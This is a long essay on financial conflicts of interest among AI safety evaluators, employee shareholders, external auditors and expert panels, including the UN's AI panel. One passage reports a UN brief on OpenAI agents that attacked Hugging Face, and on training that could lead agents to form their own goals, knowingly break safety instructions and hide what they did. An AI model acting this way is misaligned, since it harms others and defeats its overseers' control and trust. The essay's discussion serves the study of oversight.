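The company also decides what counts as dangerous, and in the August report it updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Developers have good reasons to revise thresholds as their models outgrow old tests, but each revision gives staff with a financial stake another chance to influence the result. When Anthropic's usual methods could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the next danger level for automating research, it relied on a survey of its employees, according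 to thezvi. Those employees knew the model better than anyone outside the company, but many probably owned shares that would lose value if it stayed off the market.

Anthropic had another of its models review the misalignment section before publication. Clubic reports that Claude Mythos 5 took 24 minutes and had access to internal messages, confidential documents and code. Its output described the section as broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed internally, but one passage as more reassuring than the facts justified. The model owns no shares, but it is hardly an independent reviewer, because Anthropic trained it and chose what it could read.

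### Three employees and their shares

AI companies pay staff partly in shares or options, which usually vest (become the employee's own) only after a set time at the company. If an employee who tests models reported a dangerous result, and holding back the model cut the share price by 4%, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $200,000. Most single findings would have a much smaller effect, but a recommendation to stop developing a whole line of models could cost the employee far more.

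Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, discussed this conflict publicly when he joined Anthropic in late 2025 to work on the character and values of its Claude models. He said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares fall. A commenter asked why he would take shares at all, arguing that someone evaluating Claude's character should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training was unsafe.

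Carlsmith agreed that the shares created a real conflict. They could bias a safety evaluation without the evaluator noticing, and they could give an employee interests that differed from the world's even if the employee's beliefs were accurate. But he was unwilling to give up so much money casually. He wanted to be able to donate it, and he openly gave weight to his own security, freedom and family. He decided to accept the shares for now, and to consider selling them or giving them up if his role or the situation changed.

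Another Anthropic employee replied that owning shares hardly affected his decisions. He had made a legally binding pledge to give half of them to charity, and could not recall thinking about their value when he argued internally for commercially costly measures. He thought his friends and colleagues influenced his judgement much more. A reader objected that people are often unaware of what sways them, and the social science behind medicine's conflict-of-interest rules suggests the same. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it.

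His pledge also shows why giving shares away may not remove the conflict. He said that Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar early employees donate, on up to half their shares. Under those terms, $1 million in pledged shares becomes $4 million for charity, and the charities lose $2 million if the share price halves and the match falls with it. An employee who cares deeply about those charities may worry more about the share price than one who plans to spend the money on a house. In his own case, he said, colleagues with similar aims had pledged far more, so his shares barely added to his wish for Anthropic to succeed. If so, he could also give up the shares with little loss to charity.

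Daniel Kokotajlo's case shows how a company can use shares to discourage criticism. He worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. OpenAI's exit documents asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused. He said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and the *New York Times* valued them at about $1.7 million.

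After press reports about these terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares and released former employees from the promise, so Kokotajlo kept his shares. His willingness to lose them is strong evidence that he meant his warnings, which included a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, but not that the 70% figure was accurate. For anyone using risk estimates from former OpenAI staff, it matters more how many people signed and stayed silent. If gloomier employees had more to say but signed anyway, the public heard too few gloomy estimates, even though every estimate it heard was honest.

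NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, so he gave up money by resigning rather than by speaking. After he left, he no longer had those shares to protect. Vesting rewards people for staying, so an employee who grows worried a few months before a vesting date has a reason to wait. Colleagues who stay to influence decisions from the inside keep a stake in the company while they do so.

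Carlsmith, Kokotajlo and Coxon are unusual because they discussed their shares or risked losing them. An employee who toned down a test report to protect a shareholding would have no reason to announce it, and might not be aware of doing it. The three cases show that a conflict of interest exists and that some people are ready to act against their own financial interest, but not how often the conflict changes a finding.

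### Paying safety staff without shares

A company could remove this particular conflict by paying everyone who judges its models in cash. In a footnote to his reply, Carlsmith distinguished several versions of this idea. All staff, or only safety staff, could go without shares and receive higher salaries to compensate. Alternatively, safety staff could refuse shares and accept much lower pay.

The last version is the easiest for a company and probably the worst for safety. If an engineer earns $300,000 in salary and $700,000 in shares, refusing the shares means a 70% pay cut. Carlsmith worried that such a gap would push researchers who care about both safety and money into jobs making models more powerful. Those who stayed in safety might be more dedicated, but there would be fewer of them. They would also tend to have unusually strong opinions about AI risk, which would replace one possible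 bias with another.

Paying staff the equivalent in cash avoids that problem but is expensive for a company short of money. This has become more practical at Anthropic now that its shares have a market price. The company could, for example, give safety staff the same amount in a broad investment fund. They would still gain if the whole economy prospered from AI, but the result of a single test would hardly affect their finances.

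Paying staff in cash does not make them independent, because a salary also stops if the company fails or dismisses them. Carlsmith pointed out that an employee may avoid causing trouble or annoying people to protect that salary. The second employee's claim that social pressure matters more than shares is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured the effect of either at an AI company. Even if he is right, his objection is weak, because a company can remove one source of bias and still address another.

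A more serious limitation is that the safety team does not make the final decision. Even if the team gave up its shares, an executive with a much larger holding could overrule it. The reform would make the team's report more trustworthy, and an executive who ignored a clear warning would have to justify doing so, but only if the board or the public learned what the team had reported. Fixed pay for safety staff therefore works best when they also have the right to take their findings to people who hold no shares.

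Some participants in the exchange with Carlsmith saw an advantage in owning shares, because colleagues may find a warning more persuasive from someone who will lose money along with them. One of them doubted that owning shares made warnings more persuasive to the public, which often regards talk of danger as good for business.

### What METR could see, and what it could publish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models and free computing credits. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before release. In its summary of that work, METR (2026) described the agreement as unpaid and reported that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text, and that METR had approved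 the final version.

METR, an outside evaluator, looked mainly at whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not assess the model's alignment, so its work could not support the "low" rating for misalignment. A reader who saw only that METR had been involved could easily have missed this.

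Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's outside review of that rating four weeks later, as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called it relatively lightweight because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the August report to work from. They could examine the report's argument but not the evidence behind it. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

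METR had much better access for a third piece of work, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which it published in November 2026.

| METR's work, 2026 | Subject | Access | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September (METR) | Effect of Opus 5.5 on AI research | Included ten business days of testing on five tasks | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text |
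| 20 October (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Misalignment section of the August report | Anthropic's internal report only | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| 5 November (METR) | Automated research section of the same report | Private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information; METR could reveal that it had |

In the November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. One would expect such a disagreement if a company's staff leaned towards the convenient answer on a borderline test. It could also be an honest difference over an ambiguous measure, since METR called the crossing plausible rather than certain. The disagreement became public almost four months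 after 15 July, and Anthropic had released several models in the meantime.

An evaluator's right to reveal redactions is a useful safeguard. If a company removes a damaging figure and the evaluator is not allowed to say so, readers will assume that the published evidence is complete. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers still could not check the missing evidence, but they would know to trust the conclusion less.

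### Why access can act like payment

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for early access to new models. Without that access, the evaluator cannot do the work that makes it influential, and its donors and staff may go elsewhere. A developer can give an agreeable evaluator more time and data, and not invite a difficult one back. It does not need to threaten anyone, because evaluators can foresee these consequences. The independent observer of Meta's 2020 election project described a similar arrangement as "independence by permission".

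A developer's choice of evaluator can distort the published result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three groups, given similar evidence, would put the chance that a model has crossed a danger threshold at 10%, 30% and 50%. If the developer knows their general views and invites the first group, the published estimate is 10%, though the average of the three is 30%. Companies may have chosen underwriters the same way, picking the bank that already thought most highly of them.

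METR questioned Anthropic's threshold finding in its November review, just after receiving unusually good access, which is evidence that access does not always lead an evaluator to agree with the developer. METR also has an interest in looking independent, because its reputation would suffer if it approved everything. That pressure is stronger for a well-known evaluator than for a small new one that needs its first contract and has less reputation to lose.

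### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

A dispute over FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, involved both payment and access. The test measures ability rather than danger, but developers and forecasters use such tests to judge how fast AI is improving, which affects their risk estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, presented the test in November 2024 as a set of difficult, unpublished problems. The best models at the time could solve fewer than 2% of them.

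On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. At about the same time, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned. In January 2025 people learned that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known OpenAI was paying for the work. Some might have refused to contribute if they had known.

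Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch later said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

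Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but owning them could have helped in less obvious ways, such as by showing its researchers which skills to improve. The public version of o3 solved about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, much less than OpenAI had announced. The gap does not prove cheating, because OpenAI had used more computing power, a different selection of problems and an earlier version of the model. Epoch showed some independence from OpenAI, its funder, by publishing the lower score.

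The late disclosure mattered because the test's value depended on secrecy. Someone who knew in December that OpenAI had the solutions could have treated the 25% score as provisional until Epoch repeated the test on problems OpenAI had not seen. Bero and Sterne disagreed over whether a medical trial should be marked down for its funding, but both would have wanted to know about OpenAI's funding of this test. Once outsiders knew about it, they could identify a specific weakness and ask Epoch to fix it.

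### Evaluators inside the companies

Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's September pledge of employee-like access for outside evaluators. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. It also named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

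Anthropic chooses its external evaluators and says they should not own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Its own reviewers appear to face no standard this strict, since Anthropic gives its employees shares. Anthropic argues that evaluators can see material too sensitive for the public, such as details of training and computing power, and publish conclusions about it. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

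"Dependence" is harder to define than share ownership. In December 2025, Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude with clients. Accenture is very large, so it hardly depends on Anthropic for survival, but the consultants who run the partnership would not welcome a finding that Claude was dangerous. In accounting, US rules restrict the consulting work that a firm may sell to a company it audits, partly because such work can be worth more than the audit. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose interests could favour a harsh finding because it hosts models that compete with Claude.

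METR owns no business that Anthropic could reward, but its work depends on access to models. It is debatable whether that counts as operational dependence. Embedding makes access more secure while it lasts, which should make an evaluator bolder. But evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share the staff's assumptions, much as the Anthropic employee said of his own colleagues. Rotating team members, as accounting firms must rotate the partners who lead an audit, would limit this, though the team would lose some knowledge of the company.

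### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends outside review to more companies but sets weaker conditions. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

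The outside auditor's task is to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. That is narrower than judging whether a model is safe. If a company intends its monitoring to catch 60% of dangerous behaviour and it does, the auditor can confirm that it works as intended, even if that leaves far too much risk.

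The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports. Each company therefore chooses its own auditor and method. The commitments require the auditor to be independent but do not define "independent", so they do not expressly bar an auditor that owns shares in the company, sells it other services or hopes to work there. They also do not specify who pays the auditor. Auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the results.

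The committee's independence may mean less than it seems. Under the listing rules of Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, owning a company's shares does not by itself prevent a director from counting as independent, because directors who own shares are expected to look after other shareholders. But the main concern with catastrophic risk is harm to people who own no shares, and the directors' holdings give them a conflict of interest when they judge that risk.

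The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Those meetings could produce a common definition of independence, but the companies being audited would write it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the arrangement as a light regulatory approach, which Trump called self-policing.

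### State audit laws and who should pay

States have begun to legislate for audits, and Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits of AI developers from 2028. Under a voluntary scheme, a company could cancel its auditor's access after a bad result, but a legal duty prevents this. An annual audit is still slow compared with the pace of releases. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 sixty days later, so an annual auditor would examine many risk findings only after the company had acted on them.

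In its 2025 form, California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing the audits the bill covers. The agency would publish information about the auditors and let people report misconduct. A public register would make it easier to notice that a supposedly independent auditor had other business with a developer, but it would not by itself change who picks the auditor.

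As introduced in 2025, SB 813, another California bill, would have given developers some protection against lawsuits over harm if a private organisation approved by the state's attorney general certified their AI models. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a certifier that lost its independence from the AI industry, and certifiers would have had to report every year to the legislature and the attorney general. But developers would have chosen whether to seek certification and from whom, so the most lenient certifiers might have attracted the most customers.

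An experiment on pollution auditors suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can have a large effect on what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned some factories to a system in which auditors could not choose their clients, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that other people would repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

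The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of central payment alone is unclear. Repeat measurements probably helped, and they are much easier for smoke than for the risk of misalignment. Still, a similar scheme could work for many of the tests behind a system card. Developers could pay into a common fund, a public body could assign evaluators, and a second team could rerun a sample of the tests. The hardest part would be finding enough qualified evaluators with no ties to any developer, a problem the FDA had with its drug advisers.

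Developers are also trying to influence these laws. According to thezvi, a leaked draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Thezvi considered the draft stronger than an existing federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others. A single federal standard could spare companies conflicting state rules. It could also replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, depending on who appoints the auditor and what the auditor must publish.

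## Expert panels that report on AI to governments

Governments can ask a panel of scientists to assess the evidence on AI rather than rely on evaluators that developers choose. The most international of these panels is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations created in 2025. Its members must disclose their financial stakes to the UN, but its founding resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, nor does it require members to recuse themselves when they have a conflict of interest. The EU's AI panel has stricter rules, and older panels in medicine and climate science at least have settled procedures.

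### What the UN resolution requires

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), provides for a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent an employer or a government. They write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and shorter thematic briefs when they think these are needed. They summarise existing research and may not prescribe policy.

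Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest as part of the nomination. These can include "financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence", so shares in an AI developer, a consulting contract with one or a spouse's job there could count. The duty continues after appointment, so a professor who began advising an AI company halfway through the term would have to report it.

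The resolution does not specify who reads these disclosures or what should happen when one reveals a serious conflict. It has no recusal rule or waiver system. It is stricter about voluntary contributions to the panel itself, calling for them to be public.

It also allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, and bars UN employees. The cap keeps any one company to 5% of the seats but does not limit the industry as a whole, so twenty companies with two employees each could in theory fill the panel.

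The rules are thin partly because governments could not agree on more. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Almost all the negotiators wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, but they disagreed about protecting it from governments. Developing countries wanted some say in how it ran, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. The resolution they adopted, which Oweke calls vague, did not settle how the panel would get its rules of procedure.

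### The members and their employers

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its artificial intelligence panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had selected them from more than 2,600 applicants. According to Euronews (2026), he said the panel would provide "rigorous, independent scientific insight".

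Most members are academics, but Oweke counts four whose main jobs are at big US technology firms. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists their posts. Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya. Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, a business software company. Several others, including Román Orús of Multiverse Computing and Vukosi Marivate of Lelapa AI, have founded companies.

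These biographies list jobs but not shareholdings. Large technology firms often pay senior researchers partly in shares, so the four probably have shares as well as salaries to protect. The biographies give even less information about the academics, who may have the kind of undeclared industry ties that Bak-Coleman and colleagues found in social media research.

Ukraine abstained from the vote because of another member, the Russian nominee. Its representative said he helped manage a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The panel's list describes its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, as a managing director for AI at Sberbank. His commercial tie is also a tie to a government, and a rule aimed only at private developers might miss it.

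The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* names two safeguards of members' impartiality: disclosure and service in a personal capacity. Serving in a personal capacity means that Google can't tell Barral how to vote. But members still have the same salaries and shares, which can lead to motivated reasoning even without instructions from an employer.

Four of 40 members could rarely decide a vote, but they could have more influence if the panel works by consensus, because one determined objector may then be enough to get a sentence in its report softened. The panel's first report claimed broad consensus but noted that no member endorsed every point. It did not explain how members had resolved their disagreements.

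Guterres's scientific panel is separate from the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN and its telecommunications agency convened in July 2026 and which does not claim to be a body of disinterested scientists. Its members included Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*. The commission's co-chair, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, which also employs Savarese, a member of the scientific panel.

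### Judging a named developer

Conflicts of interest matter most when a panel assesses a particular company. The UN Scientific Panel on AI assessed OpenAI in its first thematic brief, on 21 September 2026, which was about the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July. The panel's summary of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), reports that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. More seriously, it reports that current training methods could lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they had done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it said that stopping this incident was no assurance that people could reliably control more capable agents.

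Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. If an adviser reviewing a drug worked for a rival of its maker, the FDA would normally recuse the adviser or seek a waiver. The UN panel had no such rule, and its announcement does not say who drafted the brief.

The report's content offers a little evidence against industry influence. A rival's employee might welcome criticism of OpenAI's security, but criticism of current training methods affects every large developer. If the four company employees tried to protect the industry, they did not keep that criticism out of the report. But an earlier draft might have been harsher, and nobody outside the panel can check.

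Asked about Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone, Barral told reporters the same day that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026). The remark suits her employer, which has products to sell. But the panel's co-chairs made similar objections. Maria Ressa, a journalist, objected to talk of killer robots, and Yoshua Bengio said that shouting only invites others to shout back. Neither works for a commercial developer, so Barral's job isn't needed to explain her opinion.

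### What critics found missing from the first report

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that readers could not tell how the panel protected itself from industry or governments.

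The report listed its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology wealth. It did not give the amounts, separate money from help in kind, or state any conditions, so readers can't tell how much of the work the Omidyar fund supported. It also contained no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these gaps were not evidence of capture, meaning control of the panel by outside interests.

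They also objected that the report's claims about what AI can do rest heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or organisations close to them, even though the report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. One example is the estimate of how quickly the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. METR, which publishes the best-known estimates of this kind, depends on developers for access to their models.

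A panel that refused evidence from AI developers could say little about the newest models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that relying on peer-reviewed research excludes the most current information, which AI companies hold. Tucker and colleagues ask only that the panel explain how it corrects for the source of its evidence. It could, for example, mark each claim as coming from a developer, an outside evaluator with a developer's permission, or a fully independent study. Readers would then know which conclusions still hold without the developers' own figures.

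They also thought the report gave too much attention to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to the harm and inequality that existing systems cause. They noted that this emphasis matched the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but the panel had not explained how it ranked its topics, so readers could not know whether the ranking reflected the evidence or who was on the panel. Safety researchers may push a panel towards alarm, just as corporate employees may push it towards reassurance, but a list of shareholdings would reveal only the corporate pressure.

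How a report defines AI can also favour companies. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the UN panel's report defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who develop and train it. If AI seems to act by itself, its makers look less responsible for the harm it causes. Salvaggio traces the wording to earlier definitions by the OECD and the EU and attributes the change to an apparent wish to be neutral, an explanation that requires no financial motive. The panel's report also states that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm.

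The UN has addressed part of the concern about governments. According to the FAQ, the panel does not need UN review or approval for its findings, and the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work. By contrast, governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. But a UN office with its own policy mandate on technology coordinates the secretariat, which is why Tucker and colleagues want a formal barrier between the two. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, also thinks the panel's claims to independence need more support.

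Tucker and colleagues also disclose interests of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and their laboratory receives EU grants. These interests may make them more sympathetic to EU law, which they say the report undervalues, but they do not affect the observation that the declarations are missing.

### Donors who own shares in developers

Earlier criticism had focused on missing information, but in September Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. No other news organisation appears to have independently confirmed the investigation. The UN can acknowledge conflicts without admitting bias, since the resolution requires disclosure on the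 assumption that some members will have conflicts.

A tie to a donor is different from a personal shareholding. Bengio is not known to own shares in a developer, but in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is building a guardrail for AI agents. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported that LawZero had $30 million from backers including Jaan Tallinn and a philanthropy of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* lists as another LawZero backer. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reported that the Gates Foundation later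 added a grant of undisclosed size, which brought the total above $35 million.

Suppose a donor has a third of his fortune in one developer's shares and gives a nonprofit a fixed percentage of his fortune each year, currently $3 million. If the shares lose half their value, his fortune and his gift both shrink by a sixth, so the nonprofit receives $500,000 less. A panel member who owned $1 million of the same shares would also lose $500,000, but from her own savings. The nonprofit's founder might have to dismiss staff, but his own finances might not change. Unlike the shareholder's loss, the nonprofit's could be avoided if the donor decided to keep giving the same amount.

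Grants can also create a pressure unrelated to the donor's shares. LawZero will find it easier to raise money if people believe that AI agents are dangerous, and the UN panel's September brief, which Bengio helped to present, concluded that they are. A donor who worries about AI might stop supporting a researcher who publicly said the danger was small, even if the statement raised the value of the donor's shares. A safety nonprofit's funding therefore probably favours higher risk estimates, although Ahmed's emphasis on who financed the developers might lead readers to expect the opposite.

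Bengio was warning about extinction in 2023, two years before LawZero existed, so the grants to LawZero can't have caused his original concern, though they could make it harder for him to change his mind. The phrase "ties to funders" doesn't distinguish a grant from a shareholding, but publishing every member's declaration would at least let readers see the difference.

### How older panels handle declarations

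Tucker and colleagues compare the UN panel with three established bodies. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, publishes its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

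With a public database, journalists and rival experts can look for ties that a member left out. Open Payments allows similar checks on American doctors. But the experiments on disclosure suggest that readers may not know how much to correct for a tie. Some experts may also refuse to serve rather than publish their finances.

Under confidential review, members may be more candid than they would be in public, and the reviewing committee can compare cases and apply one standard to all of them. But outsiders have to trust the committee, and they can't notice omissions in forms they never see. The UN panel currently keeps disclosures confidential, as the IPCC does, but its founding rules don't provide for a comparable committee to review them.

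Timing matters in the WHO's approach because people who learn of an interest before a meeting can object while the organisers can still change who takes part, whereas after publication they can only distrust the result. Early disclosure would be harder for the UN panel's thematic briefs, since the brief on OpenAI appeared about ten weeks after the attack. But if members keep their declarations up to date, as the resolution requires, checking 40 forms for one company's name should take hours.

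Tucker and colleagues want to combine these methods. The panel would publish itemised declarations, and a standing committee would apply recusal rules and balance the teams of authors. The committee could act on conflicts, and the declarations would help the public see whether it had. They also recommend pooling donations so that no government's money pays for a particular output.

Governments wrote rules of this kind for the IPCC and its equivalent on biodiversity through assemblies of all member states. The AI panel has no such assembly to write its rules. At the appointment vote in February, the UK urged the panel's members to agree on their own procedures for writing reports and handling disagreement, and to publish them. Letting members write the rules would protect the panel from governments, but members with conflicts of interest would help decide how strictly the panel treats conflicts.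 Members could reduce that problem by asking people outside both the panel and the industry to draft the section on conflicts.

### Stricter and looser rules for other AI panels

The UN could instead have excluded people with industry ties. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, which came from Oxford during the negotiations, recommended a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government. That rule would have excluded the four company employees and might also have excluded Yutaka Matsuo, a Tokyo professor who chairs an expert committee on AI under Japan's Cabinet Office. The FDA's difficulties in recruiting drug advisers suggest that such a rule makes experts harder to recruit, though the UN had 65 applicants for every seat.

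The EU's AI Act requires the experts on its scientific panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, so an employee of Google or Microsoft would not qualify. It also makes the experts' declarations of interest public. An implementing regulation from the European Commission (2025) requires these declarations to cover relevant circumstances of close family members, and experts must update them when anything changes. The AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, can dismiss an expert who does not comply.

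These rules are stricter partly because the EU panel's advice can have legal consequences, while the UN panel can only inform governments. According to the Commission's call for experts, the EU panel's tasks include advising on which models pose a systemic risk. Developers of models in that category have extra duties, so a biased finding could save or cost one company a great deal of money.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) considers even the EU's approach too weak, because the AI Act requires the AI Office to "actively manage" conflicts of interest. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that the Commission has to eliminate conflicts, because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics and conflicts are now too widespread to manage. It adds that a company could overturn a decision in court if the panel was not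 objectively impartial. The legal argument is persuasive, since a developer facing extra duties has every reason to look for a flaw in the process. But if industry has funded as much of academia as the council believes, excluding everyone with a tie would leave few people to appoint. The Commission could instead bar only current employees and shareholders, and judge old research grants case by case.

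The International AI Safety Report has much looser rules. Bengio chairs this review of the science, which the UK commissioned after its 2023 summit on AI safety. Under the procedures for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), reports should be transparent about contributors' interests. The procedures do not include a declaration form, a reviewer of declarations or a recusal rule. Bengio appointed the writers and made the final decisions on scope and wording. Government-nominated experts advised him and could have their disagreements recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

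Giving the chair the last word makes it clear who is responsible, but it also makes the chair's interests matter more than any single member's would on a consensus panel. Bengio now co-chairs the UN panel too. A government that finds the two reports in agreement may think it has two independent opinions, even though the same person helped lead the work on both.

### Telling reviewers where to look

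A panel that cannot exclude people with conflicts of interest can ask its reviewers to check those people's work for bias. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) took this approach. Its twelve authors come from the research organisation RAND, several companies and other institutions. Three work for Irregular, which tests and audits AI models for developers and governments, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. A fourth co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring AI agents. The paper states that both companies could benefit if people follow its recommendations.

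More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations helped to rank the priorities. Five of the ten they considered most important are on the authors' own list of recommendations that could help one of the two companies. These five include auditing protocols for AI companies, which Irregular could carry out, and permission frameworks for AI agents, which fit Watertight AI's products.

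Such a large overlap does not prove bias, because people tend to found companies to solve problems they already think are important. But Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop that produced the ranking. An author who chooses the options on a list can affect the result, for example by describing one option more attractively.

RAND required independent peer reviewers with no financial interest in the affected organisations and gave them the full disclosure statement before they began. It asked them whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Reviewers in the experiment at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* received no such guidance.

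Gekker and colleagues write that research has shown such disclosure sharpens reviewers' scrutiny, but in that experiment it hardly changed the reviewers' scores. Gekker and colleagues' statement describes the questions but not the reviewers' answers, so readers can't tell whether the process changed anything. The statement also has no entry for their co-author Nicole Nichols of Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company that could gain from more spending on AI security.

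The UN panel could use the same method without publishing its members' finances. It could give outside reviewers the declarations of the members who drafted a chapter and ask whether the choice of evidence or wording favoured those members' employers or donors. Tucker and colleagues ask the panel to publish expert feedback in general. If it published these reviewers' answers, readers would learn whether a conflict had affected the text, not just that one existed.

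## Share offerings and investors who publish AI forecasts

RAND's authors told readers about their shares because their institution required it. A company that sells shares to the American public must explain the risks to buyers, who can sue if it misleads them. Bank analysts who rate the shares must disclose their bank's ties to the company. But investors who publish a forecast about AI in general, without recommending a share, usually have no legal duty to disclose their investments.

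### Why a prospectus lists dangers without probabilities

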